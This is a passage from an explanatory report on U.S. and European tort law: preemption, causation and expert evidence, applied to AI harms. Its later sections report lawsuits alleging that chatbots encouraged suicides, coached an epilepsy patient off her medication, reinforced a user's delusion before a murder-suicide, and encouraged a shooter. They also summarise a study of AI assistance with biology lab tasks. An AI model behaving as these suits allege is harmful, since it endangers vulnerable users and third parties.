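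Makers of generic drugs must copy the brand-name label and cannot strengthen its warnings on their own. In *PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011), the Supreme Court held 5–4 that this barred failure-to-warn claims against generic makers. So two patients with the same injury from the same drug can have different rights to sue, depending on whether the pharmacist gave them the brand-name or generic version.

### The Roundup ruling of 2026

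John Durnell used the weedkiller Roundup for about 20 years and developed non-Hodgkin's lymphoma. A Missouri jury awarded him $1.25 million because the label had no cancer warning. In *Monsanto Co. v. Durnell* (2026), seven Justices of the U.S. Supreme Court held that federal law barred his claim.

The federal pesticide statute bars states from imposing labelling requirements "in addition to or different from" the federal ones. Before a pesticide goes on sale, EPA must decide that its label contains every necessary warning. The statute requires EPA to guard against unreasonable risk, taking into account the costs and benefits of using the pesticide. EPA has repeatedly concluded that Roundup's active ingredient, glyphosate, is not likely to cause cancer, and Monsanto may not add a cancer warning without EPA's approval. Justice Kavanaugh found the situation the same as in *Riegel*.

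Justice Jackson, joined by Justice Gorsuch, replied that Missouri had asked for nothing more than the statute, which itself requires adequate warnings. She also read EPA's rules on precautionary statements as covering only acute hazards such as poisoning. *Roundup®, FIFRA, and Federal Uniformity* (Aidala, Burchi and Hansen, 2026) reports that the dissent also considered registration only preliminary evidence of compliance. Kavanaugh answered that comparing the two requirements at so general a level would make EPA's specific labeling decisions meaningless.

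Durnell also worried about evidence that emerges after EPA approves a label. Kavanaugh pointed out that manufacturers must report new dangers, that EPA reviews each registration every 15 years, and that anyone may petition the agency and challenge its answer in court. These procedures might improve the label for future users, but they don't compensate people who are already ill. They also depend on EPA getting the science right. In 2022 a federal appeals court set aside the agency's most recent glyphosate decision, but the approved label still bound Monsanto.

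The ruling has limits. *Supreme Court Reinforces EPA’s Primary Role in Pesticide Labeling* (2026), a law firm's alert, attributes the result to EPA's having assessed the data and decided that no warning was required. EPA does not check whether a pesticide works, and in *Bates v. Dow Agrosciences* (2005) the Court had let farmers sue over a label's claims about effectiveness. *Bates* also did not bar claims that the pesticide itself was defective, and a state may even ban a pesticide.

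### When a federal decision displaces the jury

| Case | What the federal government had decided | Could the defendant have done more on its own? | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Silkwood* | Safety rules for nuclear plants | Yes | Allowed |
| *Geier* | A gradual mix of restraints was best | Yes, but a duty to do so would have upset the plan | Barred |
| *Riegel* | This device's benefits justified its risks | No | Barred |
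| *Wyeth* | The drug's label was adequate | Yes | Allowed |
| *Williamson* | Shoulder belts were not worth requiring | Yes | Allowed |
| *Durnell* | This label needed no cancer warning | No | Barred |

Federal law is most likely to override a jury's judgment when an agency has decided how much risk to accept and required companies to follow that decision. If the agency has only set a minimum, companies may do more than it requires, so a jury can still find that they should have. *Silkwood* fits this pattern less well. Federal rules limited workers' exposure to radiation, but the jury was still allowed to punish the company because Congress had wanted victims to keep their claims.

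Preemption means that the agency's decision in effect sets how much risk the legal system tolerates. After *Durnell*, if EPA has underestimated the danger from glyphosate, users who are harmed as a result get no compensation for the missing warning.

### Attempts to preempt state AI law

As of early December 2026, no federal AI statute gave developers a preemption defence of this kind, though the federal government had tried several times to override state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some broadband funds.

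The Federal Trade Commission then proposed a policy statement under which federal law would impliedly preempt a law like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, objected that the commission has no power to preempt state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The objection has force because the defendants in the cases above pointed to a statute, or to a binding agency decision made under one, and a policy statement is neither. In his separate *Durnell* opinion, Justice Thomas questioned whether even binding agency action counts as the supreme "Law" that can displace state law.

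No court has ruled on these theories as applied to Colorado's original act. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI both sued, but the state replaced the act with a milder one in May 2026.

A draft bill in Congress would have barred states for three years from regulating the development of AI models, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. In a letter opposing the freeze, 203 state lawmakers warned that the industry would use it in court to get state measures struck down (quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026).

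The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, is narrower. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, but would preserve generally applicable law, which presumably includes negligence. In November one of its two sponsors, the Democrat Lori Trahan, proposed letting more protective state laws survive. Her Republican co-sponsor had not agreed to the changes, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that a Utah lawmaker and the head of the privacy group both doubted that Congress would enact a comprehensive AI law within a year.

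### What the state laws change

California's SB 813, signed on 9 September 2026, comes closest to addressing the compliance defence. It requires a state agency to set criteria by January 2028 for approving independent organisations that assess AI risks. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) identifies the bill's source as Fathom, which wants experts to define reasonable care in advance. LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813* describes an earlier version under which certification could have given developers a legal presumption in their favour.

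The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), contains no such presumption. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, the fact that an auditor performed an audit to a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action", which is essentially the common-law rule. Audits remain voluntary, and failing to meet a standard does not create liability by itself. The clause about audit evidence does not mention a favourable result, so a claimant could presumably use an audit that found serious weaknesses.

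An audit may also reveal little about risk. The statute defines a covered audit as one that assesses the controls a company needs to comply with state law, so if state law sets no limit on risk, the audit doesn't set one either. An industry representative on Keith's panel argued that lawmakers still had to define what an AI audit would measure.

Another California law, AB 316, prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from avoiding liability by arguing that it acted autonomously, according to the digest in *New Laws 2026*. The law leaves other defences in place, including arguments about causation and foreseeability, so a developer can still contend that nobody could have predicted what its model did.

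SB 53, California's law on safety frameworks and incident reports, also requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar. The version that New York's legislature first passed would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor's amendments removed that prohibition, which would have given courts a statutory risk standard to interpret.

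Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act of 2025, which has not become law, would have gone much further to protect developers. It offered them immunity from some claims when professionals such as doctors use their products, if the developers published specified information about the model.

The White House accord that six technology companies signed in September 2026 is voluntary and unenforceable, so it gives nobody a preemption defence. Keeping the accord's promises on internal controls and outside auditors might still help a developer in court, as following industry custom does. A jury could also hold a broken promise against the developer.

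### Can obeying a transparency law satisfy a risk limit?

Suppose two developers publish frameworks under SB 53. One will release a model only if it estimates that the yearly chance of a disaster killing 1,000 people is below one in a million. The other sets its limit at one in a thousand. At those limits, the expected number of deaths is 0.001 a year for the first developer's model and one a year for the second's. Both developers comply with the law if they follow their frameworks, so compliance cannot show that either level of risk is acceptable.

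SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. These figures determine which disasters a developer's framework has to address, but they do not limit how likely the disasters may be. The developer chooses its own limit in the framework, and California can fine it for breaking the framework.

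Under the *Restatement* commentary, SB 53 meets the requirement that a standard be recent, but not the requirement that it address the specific precaution in dispute. For instance, no official has decided whether a developer should delay a release for another month of testing. Compliance is better evidence when the dispute is about disclosure. If victims allege that a developer hid an earlier escape by its model, a prompt incident report would help refute the allegation.

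A federal transparency law would be an equally weak basis for implied preemption, because a jury can require better safeguards without interfering with a duty to publish. The FRONTIER Act comes closer to a judgement about risk, though. One definition in the Office of Rep. Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) depends on whether a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and magnitude of each. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), a cabinet secretary could restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, but would have to justify the order at a hearing if the developer asked for one. The lack of an order would not amount to approval of the model, just as the Coast Guard's inaction did not amount to approval of unguarded propellers.

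A licence could be different. Suppose Congress required a federal agency to approve each frontier model after weighing its benefits against its risks, and someone later sued the developer for leaving out a safeguard. If the statute had a preemption clause and the developer could not alter the model without permission, *Riegel* and *Durnell* would support barring the claim. If the developer could add safeguards on its own, *Wyeth* would support allowing it, unless the agency had refused that safeguard with full knowledge of the reasons for it. Developers often have to fix weaknesses soon after a release, so an agency would have good reason to let them strengthen safeguards without waiting for approval, which would also make it easier for victims to sue.

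## Proving that a risk caused a harm: expert evidence and causation

A claimant who overcomes the defences of compliance and preemption still has to prove that the defendant's conduct caused the injury. This is usually easy after a car crash, but a cancer that appears twenty years after someone breathed in a chemical looks the same as one that would have appeared anyway. The claimant therefore needs an expert, and a judge decides whether the jury may hear that expert.

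### Screening the experts

Federal judges used to ask mainly whether scientists generally accepted an expert's method. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), in which the claimants blamed children's birth defects on the morning sickness drug Bendectin, the U.S. Supreme Court told judges to assess for themselves whether the method was reliable. The First Circuit federal appeals court's decision in *Milward v. Acuity Specialty Products Group, Inc* (2011), a benzene case, lists the factors the Supreme Court suggested: whether the theory can be tested and has been, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often the method gives wrong answers, and how widely the field accepts it.

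*General Electric v. Joiner* (1997) concerned an electrician with lung cancer who had worked with toxic insulating fluids. His experts relied partly on studies of infant mice given massive doses. The Supreme Court held that a judge may exclude an opinion if there is "too great an analytical gap" between it and the data, and that appeal courts should overturn such a ruling only for an abuse of discretion. *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999) extended the screening to experts who are not scientists, such as the tyre analyst in that case, and required experts to show the same intellectual rigour in court as in their ordinary professional work.

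Claimants whose experts fail this screening usually lose without a trial.

### Why the risk has to double

Courts ask whether a substance can cause the disease (general causation) and whether it caused this claimant's disease (specific causation). They can answer the first question with studies that compare exposed and unexposed groups. A proposed final draft of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts* (2005) acknowledges that there is no scientific method for answering the second from group studies alone, so courts have relied on arithmetic to answer it.

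The best-known version comes from another Bendectin case, *Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals, Inc. v. Havner*, which the Supreme Court of Texas decided in 1997. Kelly Havner was born without fingers on her right hand, and a jury awarded her family $3.75 million in compensation and $30 million in punitive damages. More than thirty published studies had examined the drug, and none concluded that it increased the risk of such defects. The court held that the family's evidence of causation was legally insufficient.

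It explained its reasoning with a hypothetical drug. Suppose 6 people in 1,000 get a disease without the drug and 9 in 1,000 get it with the drug. Six of the nine would have gotten the disease anyway, so the drug probably did not cause any particular case. The drug would be the more likely cause only if more than 12 in 1,000 users got the disease.

The general rule follows from the same reasoning. Relative risk, *R*, is the rate of disease among exposed people divided by the rate among unexposed people. For every case that would have happened anyway, the exposed group has *R* cases, of which *R* − 1 are extra. The probability that the exposure caused a given case is therefore:

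(*R* − 1) ÷ *R*

This exceeds 50 percent only when *R* is greater than two.

*Havner* said that a relative risk of two was not a "litmus test", but the court later came close to making it one. The Supreme Court of Texas' *Merck & Co., Inc. v. Felicia Garza, et al* (2011) concerned a 71-year-old man with a long history of heart disease who died of a heart attack after taking the painkiller Vioxx for 25 days. The court required at least two sound studies showing a statistically significant doubling of the risk in people like him, and ruled for Merck. Schachtman Law's *Confusion Over Causation in Texas* (2011), a post on a lawyer's blog, objects that the court confused whether Vioxx can cause heart attacks with whether it caused this one. Nobody seriously doubted that Vioxx could cause heart attacks at high doses over long periods, but it was doubtful that a short course at a low dose had caused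 this man's. The criticism is right, because a large, careful study can show that a substance causes a disease even if it raises the risk by only a tenth.

### One death in eight

Suppose that 7 in 1,000 workers would die of leukaemia anyway and that exposure to a chemical adds one death. The relative risk is 8/7, or about 1.14, and the probability that the chemical caused any one of the eight deaths is 1/8, or 12.5 percent.

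OSHA could regulate this chemical because it adds a risk of one in a thousand, which the agency has treated as significant since the Benzene decision. But every claim for damages would fail, however careless the employer had been. If 100,000 people did this work, 800 would die of leukaemia, and the chemical would have caused 100 of those deaths. Each of the 800 families could show only a 12.5 percent chance that the chemical had caused their relative's death.

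A family could strengthen its case by ruling out other causes. If doctors knew that earlier radiation treatment caused four of the seven background deaths, the family of a worker who never had that treatment could raise the probability to one in four. To pass 50 percent, it would have to rule out the causes of more than six of the seven.

Courts recognize that they require more proof than regulators do. In a 1996 case over whether ethylene oxide had caused a brain cancer, the Fifth Circuit said that agencies act to prevent harm and that their threshold of proof is "reasonably lower than that appropriate in tort law". The First Circuit has since quoted that decision.

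With a rare disease, the reverse can happen. Acute promyelocytic leukaemia (APL) makes up 5 to 10 percent of a group of leukaemias that affects 3.5 people in 100,000 a year. Over 45 years, a person's chance of developing APL is at most about one in 6,300. If a chemical tripled that risk, it would add no more than one case per 3,200 workers, well below OSHA's threshold. Yet every exposed worker with APL could show a 67 percent probability that the chemical caused it.

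### Benzene again

In *Milward*, Brian Milward, a refrigeration technician, had used products containing benzene since 1973 when he developed acute promyelocytic leukemia (APL) in 2004. His expert, the toxicologist Martyn Smith, could not offer a statistically significant study. Smith estimated that such a study would need hundreds of thousands of heavily exposed workers and as many unexposed ones.

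Smith relied instead on several kinds of evidence. Scientists already agreed that benzene causes the wider group of leukaemias, and he thought all of them probably start in the same kind of stem cell. Benzene damages chromosomes in the bone marrow. It also inhibits an enzyme, and some cancer drugs that inhibit the same enzyme cause APL. The few studies of workers pointed the same way, and one in China found that benzene raised the risk of APL by 40 percent. (The formula turns a relative risk of 1.4 into a probability of causation of only 29 percent.)

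The trial judge excluded Smith's opinion after a four-day hearing, and the First Circuit reversed. The judge had asked whether each kind of evidence proved the link alone, but Smith claimed only that benzene best explained all the evidence together. The appeals court said the jury should choose between qualified experts who reasonably disagree. The Center for Progressive Reform (2011), an advocacy group, welcomed the ruling because some courts had made it hard for scientists to present even basic evidence of toxicity.

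*Milward* and *Havner* conflict less than they seem to, because the evidence differed. In *Havner*, thirty studies had found no added risk of the defect from Bendectin, while in *Milward*, few researchers had been able to study the link between benzene and APL. The First Circuit distinguished *Milward* from cases in which large studies had found no link. But a Texas court that applied *Garza* strictly would reject any group study of a disease too rare for researchers to show that exposure doubled the risk.

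Smith's evidence also addressed only general causation. According to the First Circuit, after the case returned to the trial court, Milward hired another doctor to testify that benzene had caused his own illness. Midpage's *Milward v. Rust-Oleum Corp*, a summary of the second appeal, reports that Milward lost because he had no admissible expert left on that question.

A December 2023 amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702 made part of *Milward* harder to rely on. The First Circuit had said that juries should generally evaluate weaknesses in the facts behind an expert's opinion. The amended rule requires the party offering the expert to show the judge that, more likely than not, the opinion has a sufficient factual basis and reliably applies a reliable method. The committee that drafted the amendment said many courts had wrongly left these questions to juries. Judges still don't have to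 decide which of two reliable experts is right, so Smith might well be allowed to testify today, but his opponents would have a stronger argument for excluding his testimony.

### What the formula leaves out

The probability of causation is calculated from the relative risk, so errors in the relative risk carry over into it. If workers exposed to a chemical also smoke more, a study may overstate the chemical's risk by including cancers that tobacco caused. The American Law Institute's draft adds that the probability applies to a claimant only if their dose, health and other exposures resemble those of the people in the study.

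Even a perfect study can make the probability look too low, because the formula counts only extra cases. Suppose the chemical also hastens the seven leukaemia deaths that would have happened anyway, so that those workers die at 60 instead of 75. Over a lifetime the study still counts eight deaths against seven, and the formula still gives 12.5 percent, although the chemical shortened all eight workers' lives. At best, the formula gives a minimum for the probability that the exposure played a part.

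An average can also hide differences between people. Suppose the chemical harms only the 10 percent of workers who carry a certain gene. One extra death per 1,000 workers then means ten extra deaths per 1,000 carriers, on top of the usual seven. A carrier's probability of causation is 10/17, or 59 percent, and everyone else's is zero. A genetic test could therefore let a carrier win a claim that would otherwise fail, even though the chemical is no more dangerous than before.

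Under the draft, the doubling rule is still reasonable when there is no better evidence about the individual. The rule is defensible as one way for a claim to reach a jury, but requiring every claimant to meet it excludes people whose illness the defendant may well have caused.

### When courts relax the rule

Judges have made exceptions where the ordinary rule would defeat a whole class of deserving claimants. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the claimant alleged that DES, a drug her mother had taken to prevent miscarriage, had given her cancer. About 200 companies had made the drug to the same formula, and she could not tell which one had made the pills her mother took. The California Supreme Court allowed her to sue companies that together had a substantial share of the market. Each would pay in proportion to its share unless it proved that it could not have made the pills.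 A company that sold a fifth of the DES would pay about a fifth of the damages in every case, which over many cases should roughly match the harm it did.

*Sindell* deals with uncertainty about who made a product, so it would not help the leukaemia families, who know whose chemical it was but cannot show that it killed any particular person.

The House of Lords went further in *Fairchild v Glenhaven* (2002). Workers had developed mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs, after several employers carelessly exposed them to asbestos. Scientists could not identify which employer's fibres had caused the cancer. The Lords held that a worker needed to show only that an employer had materially increased the risk.

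In *Sienkiewicz v Greif* (2011), the UK Supreme Court applied this rule to a woman with mesothelioma who had only one careless employer. She had also breathed the small amount of asbestos in the general air, and her work had raised her risk by 18 percent. By the formula, the probability that her work caused the disease was about 15 percent, close to the 12.5 percent in the leukaemia example, but her employer had to pay in full. In *Bostic v. Georgia-Pacific* (2014), the Supreme Court of Texas set aside a verdict in another mesothelioma case because the family had not shown an exposure that doubled the risk. A dissenting opinion objected that even low exposure can cause the disease.

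European judges may also infer causation from circumstantial evidence. In *Sanofi Pasteur* (C-621/15, 2017), a Frenchman had developed multiple sclerosis soon after a hepatitis B vaccination, and medical research had neither established nor ruled out a link. The Court of Justice held that national courts may rely on serious, specific and consistent evidence, such as the timing of the illness, the lack of family history and a significant number of reports of similar cases. They may not treat such facts as automatic proof, because the claimant still bears the burden of proof.

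Timing can mislead when a product has many users. If multiple sclerosis begins in 5 people per 100,000 each year, and ten million people get a harmless vaccine, about 42 of them will have their first symptoms within a month of vaccination by coincidence. Each could cite the timing, and the similar reports from the others, as evidence that the vaccine caused the disease.

Under proportional recovery, the defendant would pay each claimant a share of the loss equal to the probability that the defendant caused it. Each leukaemia family would receive an eighth of its loss. The table compares the rules for 100,000 workers and adds a second chemical that causes eight extra deaths per 1,000.

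| Rule | 100 of 800 deaths caused by the chemical | 800 of 1,500 deaths caused by the chemical |
|---|---|---|
| More likely than not | Pays for none | Pays for 1,500 |
| Material increase in risk | Pays for 800 | Pays for 1,500 |
| Proportional recovery | Pays the equivalent of 100 | Pays the equivalent of 800 |

Only proportional recovery makes the employer pay for the harm it did. But the families of the 100 workers killed by the first chemical get only an eighth of what they lost, while 700 families get money for deaths the chemical did not cause. In *Barker v Corus* (2006), the House of Lords limited each employer's liability in *Fairchild* cases to its share of the risk. Within three months, Parliament restored full liability for mesothelioma so that victims would still be fully compensated when some employers had gone out of business.

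American judges often relax the rule less openly. Ramakrishnan notes that a claimant with strong evidence of carelessness tends to get more leeway on causation, partly because jurors usually decide both questions in a single verdict. When a company fails to warn of a danger, many courts presume that the victim would have heeded a warning. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), Judge Calabresi reasoned that if an act is careless because it makes a particular kind of accident more likely, and an accident of that kind happens, a jury may infer that the act caused it.

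### When a chatbot is the suspected cause

Suppose 100 million people use a chatbot, 14,000 of them would die by suicide in a year anyway, and its replies lead to 1,000 more deaths. The probability of causation for each death is 1,000/15,000, or about 7 percent, so every claim that relied on statistics alone would fail. Researchers would also struggle to measure the effect, because people in distress may use chatbots more than others do.

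But a chatbot can leave evidence that a chemical does not. A developer that runs its model over the internet can keep a record of each conversation, and a claimant can ask the court to order the developer to disclose it. If a user had never mentioned suicide until the chatbot proposed it, the jury would have much better evidence than a relative risk.

The log still cannot show what the user would have done without the conversation. A developer may argue that an existing illness explains the death, or that the user's own decision means the developer did not legally cause it. American courts traditionally treated suicide as a deliberate act for which nobody else was responsible, but they make exceptions, such as when the defendant had a duty to prevent it.

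The claimant must also connect the death to what the developer did wrong. If the developer skipped a month of testing, the claimant has to show that the tests would have revealed the problem and that the developer would then have fixed it or delayed the release. Weil considers this a serious obstacle to negligence claims over AI. Ramakrishnan expects courts to make the connection easier to prove, as they have for missing warnings. Under Calabresi's reasoning, a jury could infer the connection if a developer carelessly removed a safeguard against encouraging self-harm and the chatbot then encouraged self-harm in a user who died.

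### What a model adds to an attack

If someone uses an AI model to help make a biological weapon, the victims must show that the attack would not have happened without the model. The best public evidence on how much a model helps comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In the summer of 2025, the researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, eight weeks to work through tasks that simulate the steps for producing a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 people to use leading AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

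Four people in the group with AI (5.2 percent) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with five in the group without it (6.6 percent). The relative risk was 0.79, but with so few successes the 95 percent interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks and got further through most of the intermediate steps. Both groups rated YouTube their most helpful resource.

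Hong and colleagues then pooled the results in an analysis they had not planned. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Treated as a relative risk, 1.4 gives a probability of causation of 29 percent, the same as in the Chinese benzene study. The top of the interval would give 62 percent, enough to win, and the bottom would mean AI made success less likely.

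The 29 percent is only an illustration, because the trial measured whether novices could do laboratory tasks, not whether they could carry out an attack. An attacker would also need materials, secrecy and a way to cause harm, and might already be an expert. If AI multiplied the chance of success by 1.4 at each of three independent stages, the combined relative risk would be 2.7 and the probability of causation 64 percent. The trial does not support such compounding, since the estimate for its own three-task sequence was only 1.3.

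The comparison in the trial also differs from the one a court would make. Participants could use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety filters that block dangerous requests. In a suit against one developer, the court would ask what the attacker could have done without that developer's model, using the internet and every other available model. If a rival's model would have helped as much, the defendant's model may have added almost nothing. Developers have also released much more capable models since mid-2025, so an estimate for a current model could be higher.

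A modest effect could still matter to a regulator. Suppose AI raises the yearly chance of an attack that would kill a million people from 1 in 1,000 to 1.4 in 1,000. That adds 400 expected deaths a year. After an attack, the victims' families could show only a 29 percent probability that AI caused it, and without other evidence they would recover nothing.

A chat log would be far better evidence, for instance if it showed an attacker failing repeatedly until the model identified the mistake. When an attacker has downloaded a model, the developer has no such log, and the market-share rule from *Sindell* would be an awkward substitute. Unlike DES pills, which were interchangeable, AI models differ in what they can do, so a developer's share of downloads is a poor measure of its share of the danger.

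### Letting the model's behaviour speak for itself

Claimants may struggle to find experts on frontier AI. According to Ramakrishnan, many of the best-qualified experts used to work for the leading developers and may still own shares in them, and independent testers depend on those companies for access to their models. Partly for this reason, he proposes letting claimants in cases of plain malfunction reach a jury without expert testimony about what the developer did wrong.

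The proposal adapts *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), a doctrine that lets jurors infer carelessness from the kind of accident that ordinarily happens because somebody was careless. Ramakrishnan suggests two definitions of a malfunction, which courts could use separately or together. Under one, a model malfunctions if it does something that would be a serious crime or intentional wrong if a person did it. Under the other, it malfunctions if it violates a clear safety expectation held by its users or other people. The jury could still decide that the developer had taken reasonable care.

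A malfunction would count only as evidence of carelessness, and the claimant would still have to prove causation. If a chatbot urged a user to commit suicide, the chat log might help the user's family prove both. The victims of a biological attack might persuade a judge that the public expects a model to refuse to help build weapons. The jury would then consider whether there was carelessness, but the victims would still need evidence that the attacker could not have carried out the attack without the model.

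## What courts have decided about AI harms so far

In the cases reported by early December 2026, no jury had decided whether a chatbot caused somebody's death. Judges had let a few claims over such deaths go forward, and companies had settled some. Most other suits over AI harm had got no further than allegations, but juries had reached verdicts in cases about driver-assistance software and social media.

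### The Character.AI ruling

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, spent months talking to chatbots on Character.AI, an app whose bots play invented characters. He became deeply attached to one and killed himself in February 2024, moments after his last exchange with it. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's developer, Character Technologies, along with its two founders and Google, which had supplied the company with computing power.

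In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), the defendants asked the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida to dismiss a mother's suit. At that stage, a judge assumes that the claimant's facts are true and decides only whether they would support a legal claim. Judge Anne Conway dismissed the mother's claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, partly because the conduct was directed at her son, not her. Conway let the other claims proceed, including negligence and product liability.

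The companies' main defence was free speech. Conway agreed that they could rely on their users' right to receive speech, but said they had not explained why words strung together by a language model are speech at all. They had compared the app to video games and social media without showing what it had in common with them. She was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech, so the companies could try again with better arguments. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a page on the case by the free-speech group FIRE, calls her analysis cursory.

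The judge treated the app as a product only for Garcia's complaints about its design. Garcia could argue that the app failed to check users' ages, gave its characters human mannerisms and offered no way to exclude indecent content, but she could not bring a product claim over the ideas the characters expressed. Design and ideas are harder to separate in a chatbot than in a car or a taxi app, because much of a chatbot's design consists of what it tends to say.

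On negligence, Conway found no authority for a special duty like the one a hospital owes to a confined patient. But Florida law imposes a duty on anyone who creates a "generalized and foreseeable risk of harming others" and can control it. Garcia had alleged that Google's staff warned that users might read too much into a model's words, and Conway held that releasing the app to the public was enough to create the duty. She did not ask how large the risk was. People had downloaded the app more than ten million times. A trial would have had to consider how often it did harm and what a safer version would have cost.

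Conway did not rule on whether the chatbot caused the boy's death. Causation came up mainly in the claim that the company should have warned parents. The defendants objected that Garcia had not said she routinely monitored her son's technology or read warnings. Conway thought it was enough that Garcia said she would have kept him off the app if she had known the danger.

Garcia never had to prove her case, because Character Technologies and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with her and with families in Colorado, New York and Texas, on undisclosed terms. FIRE notes that a defendant has no automatic right to appeal immediately when a judge refuses to dismiss a case, and the settlement came before any appeal court had reviewed Conway's reasoning. Other judges may find that reasoning persuasive, but they don't have to follow it.

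### Families against OpenAI

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco. Adam, a 16-year-old Californian, had died by suicide that April. His parents allege that ChatGPT encouraged him and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denies causing his death. It told the court that he had broken its terms of use by getting around its safeguards, and that ChatGPT had urged him more than 100 times to seek help.

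Dozens of similar suits followed. In February 2026, according to the National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026), the San Francisco court coordinated twelve of the cases against OpenAI so that a single judge can decide the questions they share. One is whether ChatGPT is a product or, as OpenAI's filings call it, a "software based service". If the judge agrees with OpenAI, the strict liability claims will fail, but the families could still sue for negligence.

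Some newer claims are more specific about what OpenAI should have done. Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy, died in February 2026 after she stopped taking her medicine. Her parents allege that ChatGPT drew up a 25-day plan to reduce her dose to zero and advised her not to tell her doctor. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* reports that the family relies on OpenAI's published rulebook for its models. The rulebook makes refusing to reproduce copyrighted text a rule that users cannot override, but gives less weight to its guidance on medical advice.

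This is good evidence that OpenAI knew how to build a firm refusal. It does not show that refusing every question about prescriptions would be safer overall for the more than 300 million people who, by OpenAI's count, ask ChatGPT about health each week. The family must also prove causation. About one in 1,000 adults with epilepsy dies suddenly each year, including some who take their medicine, but the family says Wan's drug level was a fifth of the therapeutic minimum.

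The parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, are suing OpenAI. They say he asked ChatGPT about ending his life 23 days before he did so, and that OpenAI alerted nobody. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports that, according to the family, the police found no history of mental illness or family conflict. If that is right, OpenAI will find it harder to attribute his death to another cause. Users who survived are suing too. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports that a Florida pastor claims ChatGPT's medical advice led him to delay treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism.

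### When the victim was not the user

Suzanne Adams's estate is suing OpenAI over her son's use of ChatGPT. In August 2025 the son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, killed her and then himself, after the chatbot had allegedly confirmed his belief that she was spying on him. First County Bank, the executor of her estate, sued in state court, and Soelberg's estate sued in federal court about three weeks later.

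OpenAI argued that the second suit duplicated the first. In April 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg let both continue, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. He reasoned that whether ChatGPT's design caused the mother's death is not necessarily the same question as whether it caused the son's suicide, but he did not decide either question. A jury could answer them differently, because the bank must show that OpenAI owed a duty to the mother, who was not its customer, and that the son's decision to kill her does not relieve the company of responsibility.

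Victims of mass shootings face the same two obstacles. After the 2025 attack at Florida State University, a woman sued OpenAI, claiming that ChatGPT had encouraged the gunman. OpenAI answered that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. On 25 November 2026, the company was still asking a federal court to dismiss the amended suits over the attack (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*).

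That defence may be weaker in the suits over a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* counts more than 30 of them. OpenAI had closed the attacker's account months earlier because of violent content, but had not told the police. The claimants can therefore point out that the company had noticed this particular person, although noticing a danger does not automatically create a duty to report it.

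### Verdicts on cars and social media

Juries have decided what two related technologies owe to the people they injure.

| Trial | Who was at fault | Award | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Benavides v. Tesla*, Miami, August 2025 | Driver 67%, Tesla 33% | About $43 million compensation from Tesla and $200 million punitive damages | Judge upheld the verdict in February 2026; Tesla said it would appeal |
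| K.G.M. against Meta and YouTube, Los Angeles, March 2026 | Meta 70%, YouTube 30% | $3 million compensation and $3 million punitive damages | Both disputed the verdict; Google, YouTube's owner, said it would appeal |
| New Mexico against Meta, Santa Fe, March 2026 | Meta | $375 million in civil penalties | Meta said it would appeal |

In the first case, a Tesla driver in Florida was using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, when he bent down to look for his phone. The car ran through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. The driver admitted that he had not been watching the road, but the jurors found Tesla partly responsible after hearing that the company let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and exaggerated what the system could do.

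The verdict matters for AI developers because it shows that a company can be held liable for its system even when the user was obviously careless. But it is one jury's view, and Tesla had won two Autopilot trials in California in 2023.

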